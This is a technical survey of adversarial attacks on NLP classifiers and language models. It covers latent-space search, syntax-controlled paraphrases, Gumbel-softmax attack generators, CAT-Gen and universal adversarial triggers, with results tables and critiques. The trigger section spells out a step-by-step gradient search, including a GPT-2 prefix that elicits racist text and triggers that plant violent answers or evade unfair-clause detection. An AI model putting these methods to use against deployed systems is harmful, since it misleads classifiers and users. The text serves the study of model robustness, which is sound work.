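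The faster method starts with a wide range and shrinks it. If it draws from distances up to 1 and finds an adversarial sentence at 0.6, it then draws from distances between 0 and 0.6. If it finds none there, it next draws from the outer half, from 0.3 to 0.6. If it finds a sentence at 0.45, the range becomes 0 to 0.45. It repeats this until the range is narrower than one ring, then checks further rings inwards and stops after a set number of failures in a row. It was about four times as fast as the simple search, with similar results. Because both methods draw at random, they can miss a closer sentence, so the distance they find is an upper limit on the smallest distance.

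Zhao, Dua and Singh attacked three SNLI classifiers by changing the hypothesis but not the premise. The weakest classifier averages the word embeddings, the second is an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and the strongest is a TreeLSTM, which follows the sentence's grammatical structure. The distances come from 1,260 test sentences, and the human judgements from a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question.

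| Target model | Test accuracy | Average distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger shifts, and Zhao, Dua and Singh suggest using the average distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available. They found the same pattern in 80 image classifiers, but tested only these three text classifiers. The larger shifts also came with less similar sentences, so another possible explanation is that a good classifier keeps its answer until the meaning changes, and is then right to give a new one. In one of their examples, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed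 the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the classifier correctly answered "contradiction".

Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that they assume small shifts preserve the correct label. Participants in the pilot study judged grammar and similarity but not the label, so the study didn't test this assumption. The content can change quickly between nearby sentences. Near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the network produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", but also "A man is playing with an elephant".

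They also tried the method on Google Translate, as it stood on 15 October 2017. A translation has no label to flip, so they wrote tests that the German output had to pass. One test required an English sentence with two verbs to have a translation with only one. The system had translated both verbs in "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating". For the generated sentence "People sitting in a living room eating", it merged "eating" into a noun, "Wohnzimmeressen", and the translation no longer mentioned anyone eating. The change in meaning between the two English sentences did not matter here, because the new sentence only had to be valid English with a faulty translation.

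### Paraphrases with a chosen syntax

An adversarial sentence for a classifier should keep the original sentence's label, and a paraphrase is more likely to do so than a sentence decoded from a nearby latent vector. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network that restates a sentence in a chosen grammatical form.

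The training data came from machine translation. A Czech–English collection contains each sentence in both languages, so translating the Czech side into English gave a second English version of each sentence, producing more than 50 million pairs. An automatic parser worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the network learned to rewrite the first sentence of a pair as the second, given the second sentence's structure.

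A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, so it is awkward to specify by hand. Iyyer and colleagues therefore used templates containing only the top two levels. For example, the template of "She drove home." is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. But the paraphrase network tended to write short, formulaic sentences and lose the meaning when it was given only a template. They solved this with two networks, the first of which expands the template into a full parse suited to the input sentence, while the second writes the paraphrase from that parse. A filter then removes paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the source or score below 0.7 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

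The attack tries ten common templates on each sentence and succeeds if at least one paraphrase turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. It chooses the templates without using information from the target model. For comparison, Iyyer and colleagues translated the same sentences into Czech and back, and took the ten most probable results. The target models were LSTM classifiers for SST, a film-review sentiment dataset, and SICK, an inference dataset with short, simple sentences.

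| Dataset | Method | Held-out examples broken | Paraphrases with the original label, by human judgement | Broken after retraining on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Chosen syntax | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK | Chosen syntax | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

The new network mostly moves phrases, whereas back-translation mostly swaps words. For example, the network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which the sentiment classifier mislabeled. A synonym search could not find this change, because nearly all the words stay the same.

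Crowdworkers gave nearly a quarter of the misleading paraphrases a different label from the original. They labelled only the paraphrases, so some of these differences may reflect ordinary disagreement about the reviews. In other cases the template did not suit the sentence. When given a question template for "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", the network produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Retraining on paraphrases made the attack less effective without lowering accuracy on the original SST test set, but Iyyer and colleagues tested this only with the templates they had used for retraining.

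### Letting a gradient pass through a word choice

Neither attack uses the target model to train its generative network. Zhao, Dua and Singh query the target model during the search, and Iyyer and colleagues query it only at the end. An attacker who wants a network that writes misleading text by itself has to train it on the target model's loss, but the gradient cannot pass back through the discrete choice of a word.

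Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed a way round this for discrete choices in general. (Another group found the same method independently and named it the concrete distribution.) It starts from a known procedure for picking word *i* with probability π*ᵢ*. For each word, draw a random number *uᵢ* between 0 and 1, compute the noise *gᵢ* = −ln(−ln *uᵢ*), and pick the word with the highest ln π*ᵢ* + *gᵢ*. All the randomness is now in *g*, which does not depend on the network's weights. What remains is the step of picking the highest value, and Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth function, the softmax:

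*yᵢ* = exp((ln π*ᵢ* + *gᵢ*)/τ) / Σ*ⱼ* exp((ln π*ⱼ* + *gⱼ*)/τ)

The result is a set of weights *yᵢ* that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close they come to a single choice. Take a decoder with three possible words and one draw of the noise:

| Word | Probability π | Noise *g* | ln π + *g* | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.41 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
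| dull | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| long | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

An ordinary draw would return "dull", but the attack generator passes the target model a blend of the three embeddings. At τ = 1, the blend is about 0.37 "good", 0.56 "dull" and 0.08 "long". If the decoder's probability for "good" rises slightly, the blend changes slightly and so does the target model's loss. This lets the gradient pass from that loss back to the decoder's weights.

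The target model, however, was built to take real words as input, not blends of them. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a real word but makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says only that one "might hope" for the resulting gradient to approximate the true one. An older alternative, the score-function estimator, uses real discrete choices and treats the outcome as a reward. Its gradient is correct on average but so noisy that training is slow.

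### Reviews written from scratch

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax to train an attack generator directly against a TextCNN, a convolutional classifier common in industry. Once trained, the generator needs no source text or further access to the classifier.

It is a conditional VAE, meaning that the decoder receives a second vector for the desired label along with the latent vector. To stop the decoder from ignoring the latent vector, Ren and colleagues raised the weight of the KL term gradually from 0 to 1 and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. They first trained the VAE on real reviews, then trained it further on the sum of three losses:

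*L* = *L*(VAE) + φ*L*(attack) + *L*(discriminators)

The first term keeps the text close to real reviews in general. The second is −ln *p*(wrong label) under the target model, whose parameters stay fixed, multiplied by a coefficient φ that the attacker chooses. The third comes from a set of discriminators, one for each label. The discriminator for positive reviews, for example, learns to separate real positive reviews from texts that the generator wrote as positive, while the generator learns to make them harder to separate. The attack term thus moves a "positive" text towards texts that the target model labels negative, while the discriminator keeps it similar to real positive reviews.

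Ren and colleagues tested two uses of the trained model. In the first, the model rewrites a given review, so it can be compared with methods that edit existing text. The data were short Rotten Tomatoes reviews and longer IMDB reviews. The comparison methods were FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and DeepFool, which are image attacks adapted to text by choosing the word whose embedding is nearest the altered one, and TextBugger, which uses misspellings and synonyms.

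| Method | Success on Rotten Tomatoes | Success on IMDB | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change of 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.3% | not given |
| FGSM | 25.7% | 36.2% | 0.7 |
| DeepFool | 28.5% | 23.9% | not given |
| TextBugger | 85.1% | 90.5% | 0.05 |
| Conditional VAE | 87.1% | 92.8% | 0.014 |

The VAE's success rate is about two points higher than TextBugger's. Its speed advantage is larger, but the times leave out training, which took about an hour for Rotten Tomatoes and three for IMDB. The VAE saves 0.036 seconds per text compared with TextBugger, so it makes up for an hour of training only after 100,000 texts. The method suits an attacker who wants a very large number of reviews. Ren and colleagues describe the rewritten reviews as meaningful and fluent, but in one of their examples "saw the movie" became "read this movie".

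In the second use, the generator writes reviews from only random latent vectors and a chosen label. An ordinary VAE, without the attack loss, misled the target model with 10.3% of its Rotten Tomatoes texts and 20.1% of its IMDB texts. With the extra losses, the rates rose to 90.2% and 93.9%. Ren and colleagues checked 100 texts by hand for each setting, counting a text as valid if a person would give it the intended label but the target model would not. They also trained a version without the discriminators to find out what the discriminators contributed.

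| Dataset | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Reported "perplexity" | Valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| | no | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| | no | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the success rate rose slightly while the attack became almost worthless. The easiest way to get a "positive" review labelled negative is to write "bad" in it, and then the target model is right. (The printed formula for perplexity leaves out the exponential. If Ren and colleagues computed it as printed, the Rotten Tomatoes values correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 16 and 1,500.)

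The texts were also fairly varied. In a sample of one million, fewer than 18% of the four-word sequences in an average text also occurred in the training data. More than 70% of the texts differed from every other generated text in over a fifth of their four-word sequences. However, about a quarter of the hand-checked texts failed the validity test. Every new target model also requires either new training or successful transfer.

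### The same opinion about a different product

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed *CAT-Gen* as a middle way between making small edits and generating text without a source. They argue that word substitution gives little variety and that searches in latent space often lose the original meaning. For example, they show the latent-space method of Zhao, Dua and Singh turning "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married". CAT-Gen changes one attribute of the text that should not affect the label. In a product review, this attribute is the product category, since a customer can be equally happy with a knife or a phone case.

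They used Amazon reviews of at most 25 tokens in ten categories, and trained the system in stages:

1. An encoder and a decoder learn to copy reviews, with the category as an extra input. A separate classifier learns to recognise the category from 60,000 reviews per category, balanced between positive and negative so that the category says little about the sentiment.
2. The decoder learns to write a review for a different category. The category classifier supplies the loss, and Gumbel-softmax carries its gradient back through the words.
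3. For each review to be attacked, the system writes versions for the other categories and keeps the one on which the target model has the highest loss for the original label.

Only the third stage involves the sentiment classifier under attack. The more categories the system could try, the lower that classifier's accuracy fell.

In a successful example, a positive review of a kitchen knife became a review of a phone case, with "amazing knife" changed to "amazing case" and "the same old knife" to "the same old kindle". No synonym table would list these replacements, yet they kept much of the sentence's structure. But the decoder also changed "only switched because" to "only problem because", which makes the review sound less positive.

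Wang and colleagues compared their texts with those from TextFooler and from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They measured variety with BLEU-4, which is based on how many word sequences of up to four words two texts share. They computed it between each attack and its source, so a lower score means less of the source remains. They measured fluency by perplexity under three pretrained language models.

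| Measure (lower is better for the attack) | TextFooler | Genetic attack | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 against the source | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
| Perplexity, model trained on Google Billion Words | 1,853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WikiText-103 | 1,805.4 | 1,188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WMT news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |

CAT-Gen has the lowest perplexity under two of the language models, but TextFooler does better under the third, so the claim that CAT-Gen is more fluent depends partly on which model measures it. BLEU-4 is also a questionable measure of variety. CAT-Gen's score of 38.8 shows that it changes much more of the text, which is the aim when it replaces a knife with a phone case, but text that strayed too far from its source would also score low.

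CAT-Gen texts were more likely than word-replacement attacks to mislead models other than the original target. Wang and colleagues collected attacks that had all misled one convolutional classifier, then tested them on a retrained version of that classifier and on an LSTM classifier. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 84.7% of the TextFooler texts and 82.9% of those from the genetic attack, but only 49.3% of the CAT-Gen texts. For the LSTM, the figures were 85.6%, 80.5% and 51.5%. Most of the word-replacement attacks thus relied on quirks of the original trained model.

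This counts as transfer only if the texts kept their labels, which Wang and colleagues assumed. If changing the category sometimes turned a positive review into a negative one, a second classifier would also label it negative, and the experiment would count that correct answer as an error. Their adversarial training experiment gives some evidence on whether the texts kept their labels. They added attacks from one method at a time to the training data, retrained the convolutional classifier and tested it on held-out attacks. The table gives its accuracy.

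| Added to the training data | Original test set | TextFooler attacks | Genetic attacks | CAT-Gen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler attacks | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic attacks | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| CAT-Gen attacks | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on CAT-Gen texts raised accuracy on new CAT-Gen texts from 49.3% to 92.5%. The classifier could not have learned to predict the assumed labels so well if they had been wrong at random, but it could have learned a consistent fault of the generator, such as inserting "problem" into positive reviews. Training on word replacements barely helped against CAT-Gen, and vice versa, which suggests that the two kinds of attack expose different weaknesses.

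Wang and colleagues report that Gumbel-softmax could make CAT-Gen's training unstable and that its decoder sometimes just repeated the input. CAT-Gen also needs another round of training for every new attribute. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, removed that requirement by starting from BART, a pretrained model that reconstructs its input text. For each new sentence, their system CASPer takes about 100 gradient steps to find small additions to BART's internal states. These are meant to give the output a desired attribute while keeping BART's word probabilities close to their original values. To change the attribute, the user only has to swap the attribute model. When asked to mention a place, CASPer changed a reviewer's "group of friends" to a group of "Fairfax Bay friends". Madaan and colleagues built CASPer for testing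 models and also used it to turn negative reviews positive. That use changes the correct label on purpose, so the tester has to compare the model's answer with the new label.

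## One prefix for every input: the gradient search of 2019

CASPer has to start again for each sentence. In 2019, two research groups used a single search, which an attacker runs in advance to find a universal trigger.

### Forerunners

The idea of one change for all inputs came from research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's label for most photographs when added to their pixels. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would, adds it, and scales the result back to a fixed size limit. Patterns found using 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. A pattern made for VGG-19 also changed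 54% to 74% of the labels on five other networks.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced attacks that add text instead of editing it. Jia and Liang appended one distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed the key words, made up an answer and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the attack could instead add any ten words, grammatical or not, the average for four models fell to 6.7. But the program built each distractor from the question and chose the most damaging version for each model, so every question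 needed its own distractor.

Wallace and colleagues combined the two ideas by adding the same text to every input.

### One loss for a whole dataset

Let *x* be a text from a dataset *D*, *t* the trigger, *f* the target model and *ỹ* the label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

*t*\* = the trigger *t* with the smallest E[*L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*))]

Here *t*; *x* is the trigger followed by the text, *L* is the loss for the attacker's label, and E is the average over all texts in *D*. An attack on a single text minimizes the same loss without the average.

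A low average loss usually means many wrong labels, but not always. Suppose that with trigger A, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 on each of two reviews. Both labels flip, and the average loss is 0.51. With trigger B, the probability is 0.99 on one review and 0.45 on the other. Only one label flips, but the average loss is 0.40, so the search picks B. The loss still guides the search better than the number of flipped labels, because it changes when a token makes a text slightly easier to flip, while the number of flipped labels often stays the same.

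### The search step by step

For a trigger that turns positive film reviews negative, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a length, such as three words, and start with "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every review in a batch of positive ones, and compute the loss for "negative".
3. For each position in the trigger, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding there, and average it over the batch.
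4. Use this average to score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at that position, and keep the *k* best.
5. Go through the positions from left to right. Try each of the *k* candidates in the trigger, run the model on the batch to get the actual loss, and keep the best result or the best few.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

The score in step 4 is HotFlip's estimate, (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*, except that *g* is now the average gradient over the batch. The search chooses the candidate with the lowest score. The three candidates from the HotFlip example illustrate the effect of averaging. The current token is still at (0, 0), but the batch now contains two inputs. The gradient is (−3, 0) for the first, as before, and (0, −3) for the second, so the average is (−1.5, −1.5).

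| Candidate | Embedding | Estimate for input 1 | Estimate for input 2 | Estimate with the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.7, 0.7) | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| b | (1, 0) | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

Token b is the best choice for the first input alone and c for the second, but a has the best average because it helps with both. The last column is the mean of the two before it because the estimate is linear in the gradient, so the search needs only one averaged gradient, however many texts the batch contains. A universal trigger can exist only if the same change pushes the model the same way on many texts. If the gradients were (−3, 0) and (3, 0), for example, they would cancel, and the search would find no promising replacement.

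Scoring the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per word and position, and Wallace and colleagues found that this required less computation than running any of their models once. Most of the computation goes into step 5. If the search tries 20 candidates at each position and keeps one trigger each time, a three-word trigger needs 60 runs over the batch. These runs protect the search against bad estimates.

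Wallace and colleagues kept 20 candidates per position for most tasks, 40 for SNLI and 100 for GPT-2. Using more candidates greatly improved the results. Beam search made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably on SQuAD, where they kept five triggers at a time. Restarting the search from different points led to similar losses each time, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

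### Sub-words and ELMo

This scheme does not directly fit GPT-2, which splits text into sub-words in a way that depends on the neighbouring characters. After the search replaces one token, the resulting text may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose, so the attacker would be optimizing a sequence that the model never receives. Wallace and colleagues turned the trigger back into text after each replacement and split it again. For triggers of three to six tokens, the split rarely changed enough to matter.

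ELMo, a language model from 2018, gives a word a different embedding in every sentence, so there is no fixed table of word embeddings to search. ELMo does have a fixed embedding for each character, so the search builds a made-up word from single characters, starting from "aaaa". The search may use only ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, not the special symbols that mark where a word begins and ends.

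### Film reviews

For the two-label film reviews, Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They searched for triggers on the development set, excluding sentiment words, and measured the triggers' effect on the test set.

The prefix "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, so it must have flipped the labels of at least 66% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" (Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*) lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer prefixes lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word prefix and 13% with a ten-word prefix.

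The ELMo-based classifier lost less accuracy, though the attack was also smaller. One made-up four-character word lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another lowered it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

### One word in front of a hypothesis

For SNLI, the search added a single word to the front of the hypothesis. It averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. A third model, Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings, was used only to test transfer. The table gives average accuracy for the five best triggers against each correct label.

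| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Held-out model with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

Decomposable Attention labelled 99.4% of entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was placed in front of the hypothesis. The triggers worked about as well on the held-out model as on the two whose gradients were used to find them, although ESIM lost clearly more accuracy than the other two models on neutral pairs. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the held-out model shares its training data and architecture with one of the attacked models.

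The near-zero accuracies may also overstate the models' errors, because a trigger can change the correct label. Adding "sad" to the start of the hypothesis made Decomposable Attention label 94% of the entailment pairs neutral. If the hypothesis is "Animals are outdoors", the trigger produces "Sad animals are outdoors". A photo caption that mentions two running dogs no longer guarantees that, so neutral would be the right answer. But most SNLI hypotheses begin with an article, and "sad a man is outside" is hard to read as anything but a mistake. Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to relabel the pairs, so the share of real errors is unknown.

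### Planting an answer in a paragraph

On SQuAD, the attack tries to make the model give a particular answer, which Wallace and colleagues chose in advance for each type of question: "new york" for "where", "january 2014" for "when", "donald trump" for "who" and a violent phrase for "why". The trigger contains this answer, and the search changes only the words around it. The loss is the sum of two terms, one for the start position of the model's answer and one for the end position. The resulting triggers consist largely of question words and punctuation.

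Wallace and colleagues ran the search on BiDAF, a deliberately simple model, using 2,000 examples held back from the training data. They tested on every question of the relevant type in the development set and counted only exact matches with the planted answer. They also measured how often a model picked the planted answer when that answer alone was placed before the paragraph. The table shows this rate first, then the rate with the surrounding words added. QANet has a different architecture, while the last two models are BiDAF variants that represent words differently.

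| Question (number) | BiDAF, attacked | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155) | 0.6% → 31.6% | 3.2% → 14.2% | 12.9% → 49.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |
| Who (1,109) | 13.8% → 48.3% | 14.5% → 21.9% | 1.0% → 4.2% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| When (713) | 28.6% → 44.0% | 19.2% → 20.8% | 26.5% → 31.4% | 7.7% → 18.0% |
| Where (478) | 16.9% → 46.7% | 5.4% → 9.4% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 0.2% → 9.4% |

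On the attacked model, the words surrounding the planted answer raise the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points. Much of the apparent transfer to other models comes from the planted answer alone. QANet answered 20.8% of "when" questions with the planted date when given the full prefix, and 19.2% when only the date was placed in front of the paragraph.

To improve transfer, Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF from a different random starting point and ran the search on both copies. For "why" questions, this produced the same trigger as before. For the other types, success rose in seven of the nine combinations of question type and new model, most sharply from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions on the ELMo version. Success on the original BiDAF fell for each of these types. A trigger made for one copy evidently exploits some features specific to that copy.

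The paper's best-known figure, that 72% of "why" questions received the violent answer, comes from an attack on the ELMo version of the model. On the model that supplied the gradients, the rate was 31.6%. Wallace and colleagues removed words from the trigger for "why" questions, querying the ELMo version to find the best shorter form, which raised success on that version from 49.7% to 72.9%. Because the attacker has to query the new model, the result combines transfer with a black-box attack.

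An attacker can also change the planted answer without repeating the search. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger raised success on BiDAF from 46.7% to 49.2%. Changing the date or the violent phrase also raised success, but changing the name used for "who" questions lowered it from 48.3% to 40.8%.

### A prefix for GPT-2

GPT-2 continues a given text, so it has no label to flip. A single fixed output is not a realistic aim either, since a good language model adapts its continuation to the user's text. Wallace and colleagues instead searched for a prefix that leads the model to produce a certain kind of content, namely racist statements. For a target statement with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

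Σ*ᵢ* ln(1 − *p*(*yᵢ* | *t*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁))

where *x* is the user's text. Each term falls as the model gives the next token of the statement a higher probability. At first they averaged the loss over racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user texts. Thirty racist statements that they wrote themselves, with no user text at all, worked about as well.

The search ran on the smallest released GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. It returned six sub-word tokens that make no sense together and include the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues then sampled 100 continuations and labelled them by hand, a judgement that they call highly subjective. They counted 63% as explicitly racist. With only the group's name as the prompt, the figure was 2%, so the name does not explain the effect. The same trigger also worked on the version with 345 million parameters, which produced explicitly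 racist text in 58% of samples and wrote more fluently. (The four categories for the smaller model add up to 110%, so at least one of its percentages is wrong.)

These percentages come from prompts that contained only the trigger. Wallace and colleagues printed examples for prompts that also contained a user's text, but gave no success rate for them. The experiment measures how reliably the trigger produces racist text by itself, and gives much weaker evidence that it does so regardless of what the user writes.

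### Stepping through embedding space

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed a similar attack in parallel, described in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019). Two of them had worked on the universal image patterns, and their method is closer to image attacks. It starts with random words. In each round it uses the gradient to move every trigger word's embedding a step, as an image attack would change pixels, and then replaces the result with the vocabulary word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. A targeted attack steps against the gradient of the loss for the attacker's label, while an untargeted attack steps along the gradient of the loss for the correct label.

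In the example with two inputs, a step against the average gradient leads from (0, 0) towards the upper right, where the word is again a. A fourth candidate at (2, 0) would have an estimated change in loss of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, so the search of Wallace and colleagues would rank it above a. The projection would still choose a, because (2, 0) points 45 degrees away from the step. The linear estimate thus favours long jumps, for which it is least reliable, so Wallace and colleagues need the extra runs of the model to detect its errors. The projection method includes no check that the chosen word lowers the loss.

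Behjati and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort AG's News articles into four topics. Against an LSTM with 93.4% accuracy, adding the single word "abandonware" lowered accuracy to 49.7%. Two words lowered it to 30.1% and three to 25.4%. The test set has equal numbers of articles on each topic, so a classifier that gives every article the same label scores 25%, and the attacked LSTM labelled nearly everything as science and technology. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about five points, so the choice of words matters more than the fact that words were added.

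The steep drop from a single word was specific to that network. One word left a bidirectional LSTM at 89.1% accuracy and a network that averages over all positions at 87.9%. With three words, accuracy fell to 28.5% and 25.2%. The target label also made a large difference. Three words lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 26.8% when the attack aimed for science and technology, but only to 69.2% when it aimed for sports.

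Wallace and colleagues tried a version of the projection that used ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity, and found that it converged more slowly than the linear estimate. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on film reviews with three-word triggers. The comparison also included triggers chosen by hand and a search that draws candidates at random and keeps those with the best loss.

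| Trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| One word chosen by hand and repeated | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Small step, then nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random candidates, best loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Search of Wallace and colleagues | 8.6% | 9.3% |

On positive reviews, the projection did worse than writing "bad bad bad". Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words, and their best trigger for positive reviews was "sucks lifeless lifeless". A human might also hesitate over a review that starts this way, so their 8.6% does not show a stronger attack than the 29.1% of Wallace and colleagues. The gap between the gradient and random candidates on positive reviews was probably small for the same reason, since a random draw soon finds a word like "lifeless" when the vocabulary contains many such words.

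### The same search on other models

The 2019 experiments covered few classifiers. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran Wallace and colleagues' search on three architectures, each with several kinds of embedding. (This Li did not work on BERT-Attack.) They used three-word prefixes, excluded sentiment words and kept only texts of more than ten words. They measured attack success as the share of texts from other classes that received the target label. The target was "negative" for film reviews and "business" for AG's News.

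| Embeddings | Film reviews: LSTM | Film reviews: convolutional | Film reviews: self-attention | News: LSTM | News: convolutional | News: self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for the task | 53% | 100% | 43% | 30% | 100% | 2% |
| GloVe | 43% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 88% | 0% |
| FastText | 85% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| BERT | 43% | 25% | 16% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

GloVe and FastText give each word one fixed embedding, while BERT and ELMo compute embeddings from the context. The same procedure found a perfect trigger for some classifiers and no working trigger for others. Convolutional networks were easy to attack unless they used BERT. The low success rates on news may partly reflect the choice of "business", which Behjati and colleagues had also found harder to trigger than science and technology.

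Transfer also depended on the embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues measured it as the ratio of a transferred trigger's success to that of a trigger made for the target model. On film reviews, triggers from an LSTM with FastText had ratios of 70% to 100% on the other classifiers with FastText or GloVe, but at most 12% on those with BERT. On Yelp reviews, such triggers reached at most 20% even on classifiers with GloVe. Access to a similar model's gradients is therefore not always enough for an attack to succeed.

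The right data may matter less than the objective suggests. Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the batch with a single review and averaged the gradient over ten copies of its embeddings, altered, for example, by adding a little random noise. On film reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words matched those from the full search, and the success rates were often equal. The shortcut was unreliable elsewhere. On Yelp reviews, the version with random noise failed completely against three convolutional classifiers, while the full search succeeded against them at least 91% of the time.

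### Length and position in contract clauses

In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) studied a case where someone has an obvious reason to add a trigger. Software can warn consumers about unfair clauses in an online platform's terms of service, and the company that drafts the terms would prefer to avoid the warning. The data were 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, and legal experts had marked about one in ten clauses as unfair. The target model was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, further trained on these clauses. Xu and colleagues kept each contract whole when they split the data, so no contract supplied clauses for both the search and the test.

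They ran the search for three lengths and three positions, first with all tokens and then with whole words only. The table shows accuracy on unfair clauses, with the result for all tokens first. Without a trigger, it was 80.1%. (Xu and colleagues give the same number elsewhere as an F1 score, so the starting point is not certain.)

| Trigger length | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
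|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 56.7% / 58.4% | 59.9% / 60.8% | 60.2% / 62.9% |
| 5 tokens | 31.4% / 37.1% | 43.6% / 46.6% | 43.1% / 48.1% |
| 8 tokens | 12.8% / 13.9% | 16.9% / 19.7% | 19.2% / 22.6% |

The trigger's length affected accuracy much more than its position. Lengthening the trigger from three tokens to eight lowered accuracy by about 40 points or more in every column, while moving it changed accuracy by at most 12 points. The trigger always worked best at the beginning. The attack also worked in the other direction, with eight whole words at the beginning lowering accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 9.0%.

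The beginning was also the best place for a single word against the LSTM of Behjati and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 49.7% with the word at the beginning, 92.0% with it in the middle and 88.7% with it at the end. With five words, the position hardly mattered, so an attacker who can add more words has less need to find the best one. The best position also depends on the model, since one word did more damage to their bidirectional network at the end. Wallace and colleagues moved SQuAD triggers from the front of the paragraph to the end. Success fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who" questions but rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for "why" questions. Since they had optimized these triggers for the front, the losses may come from the move itself and not from the new position.

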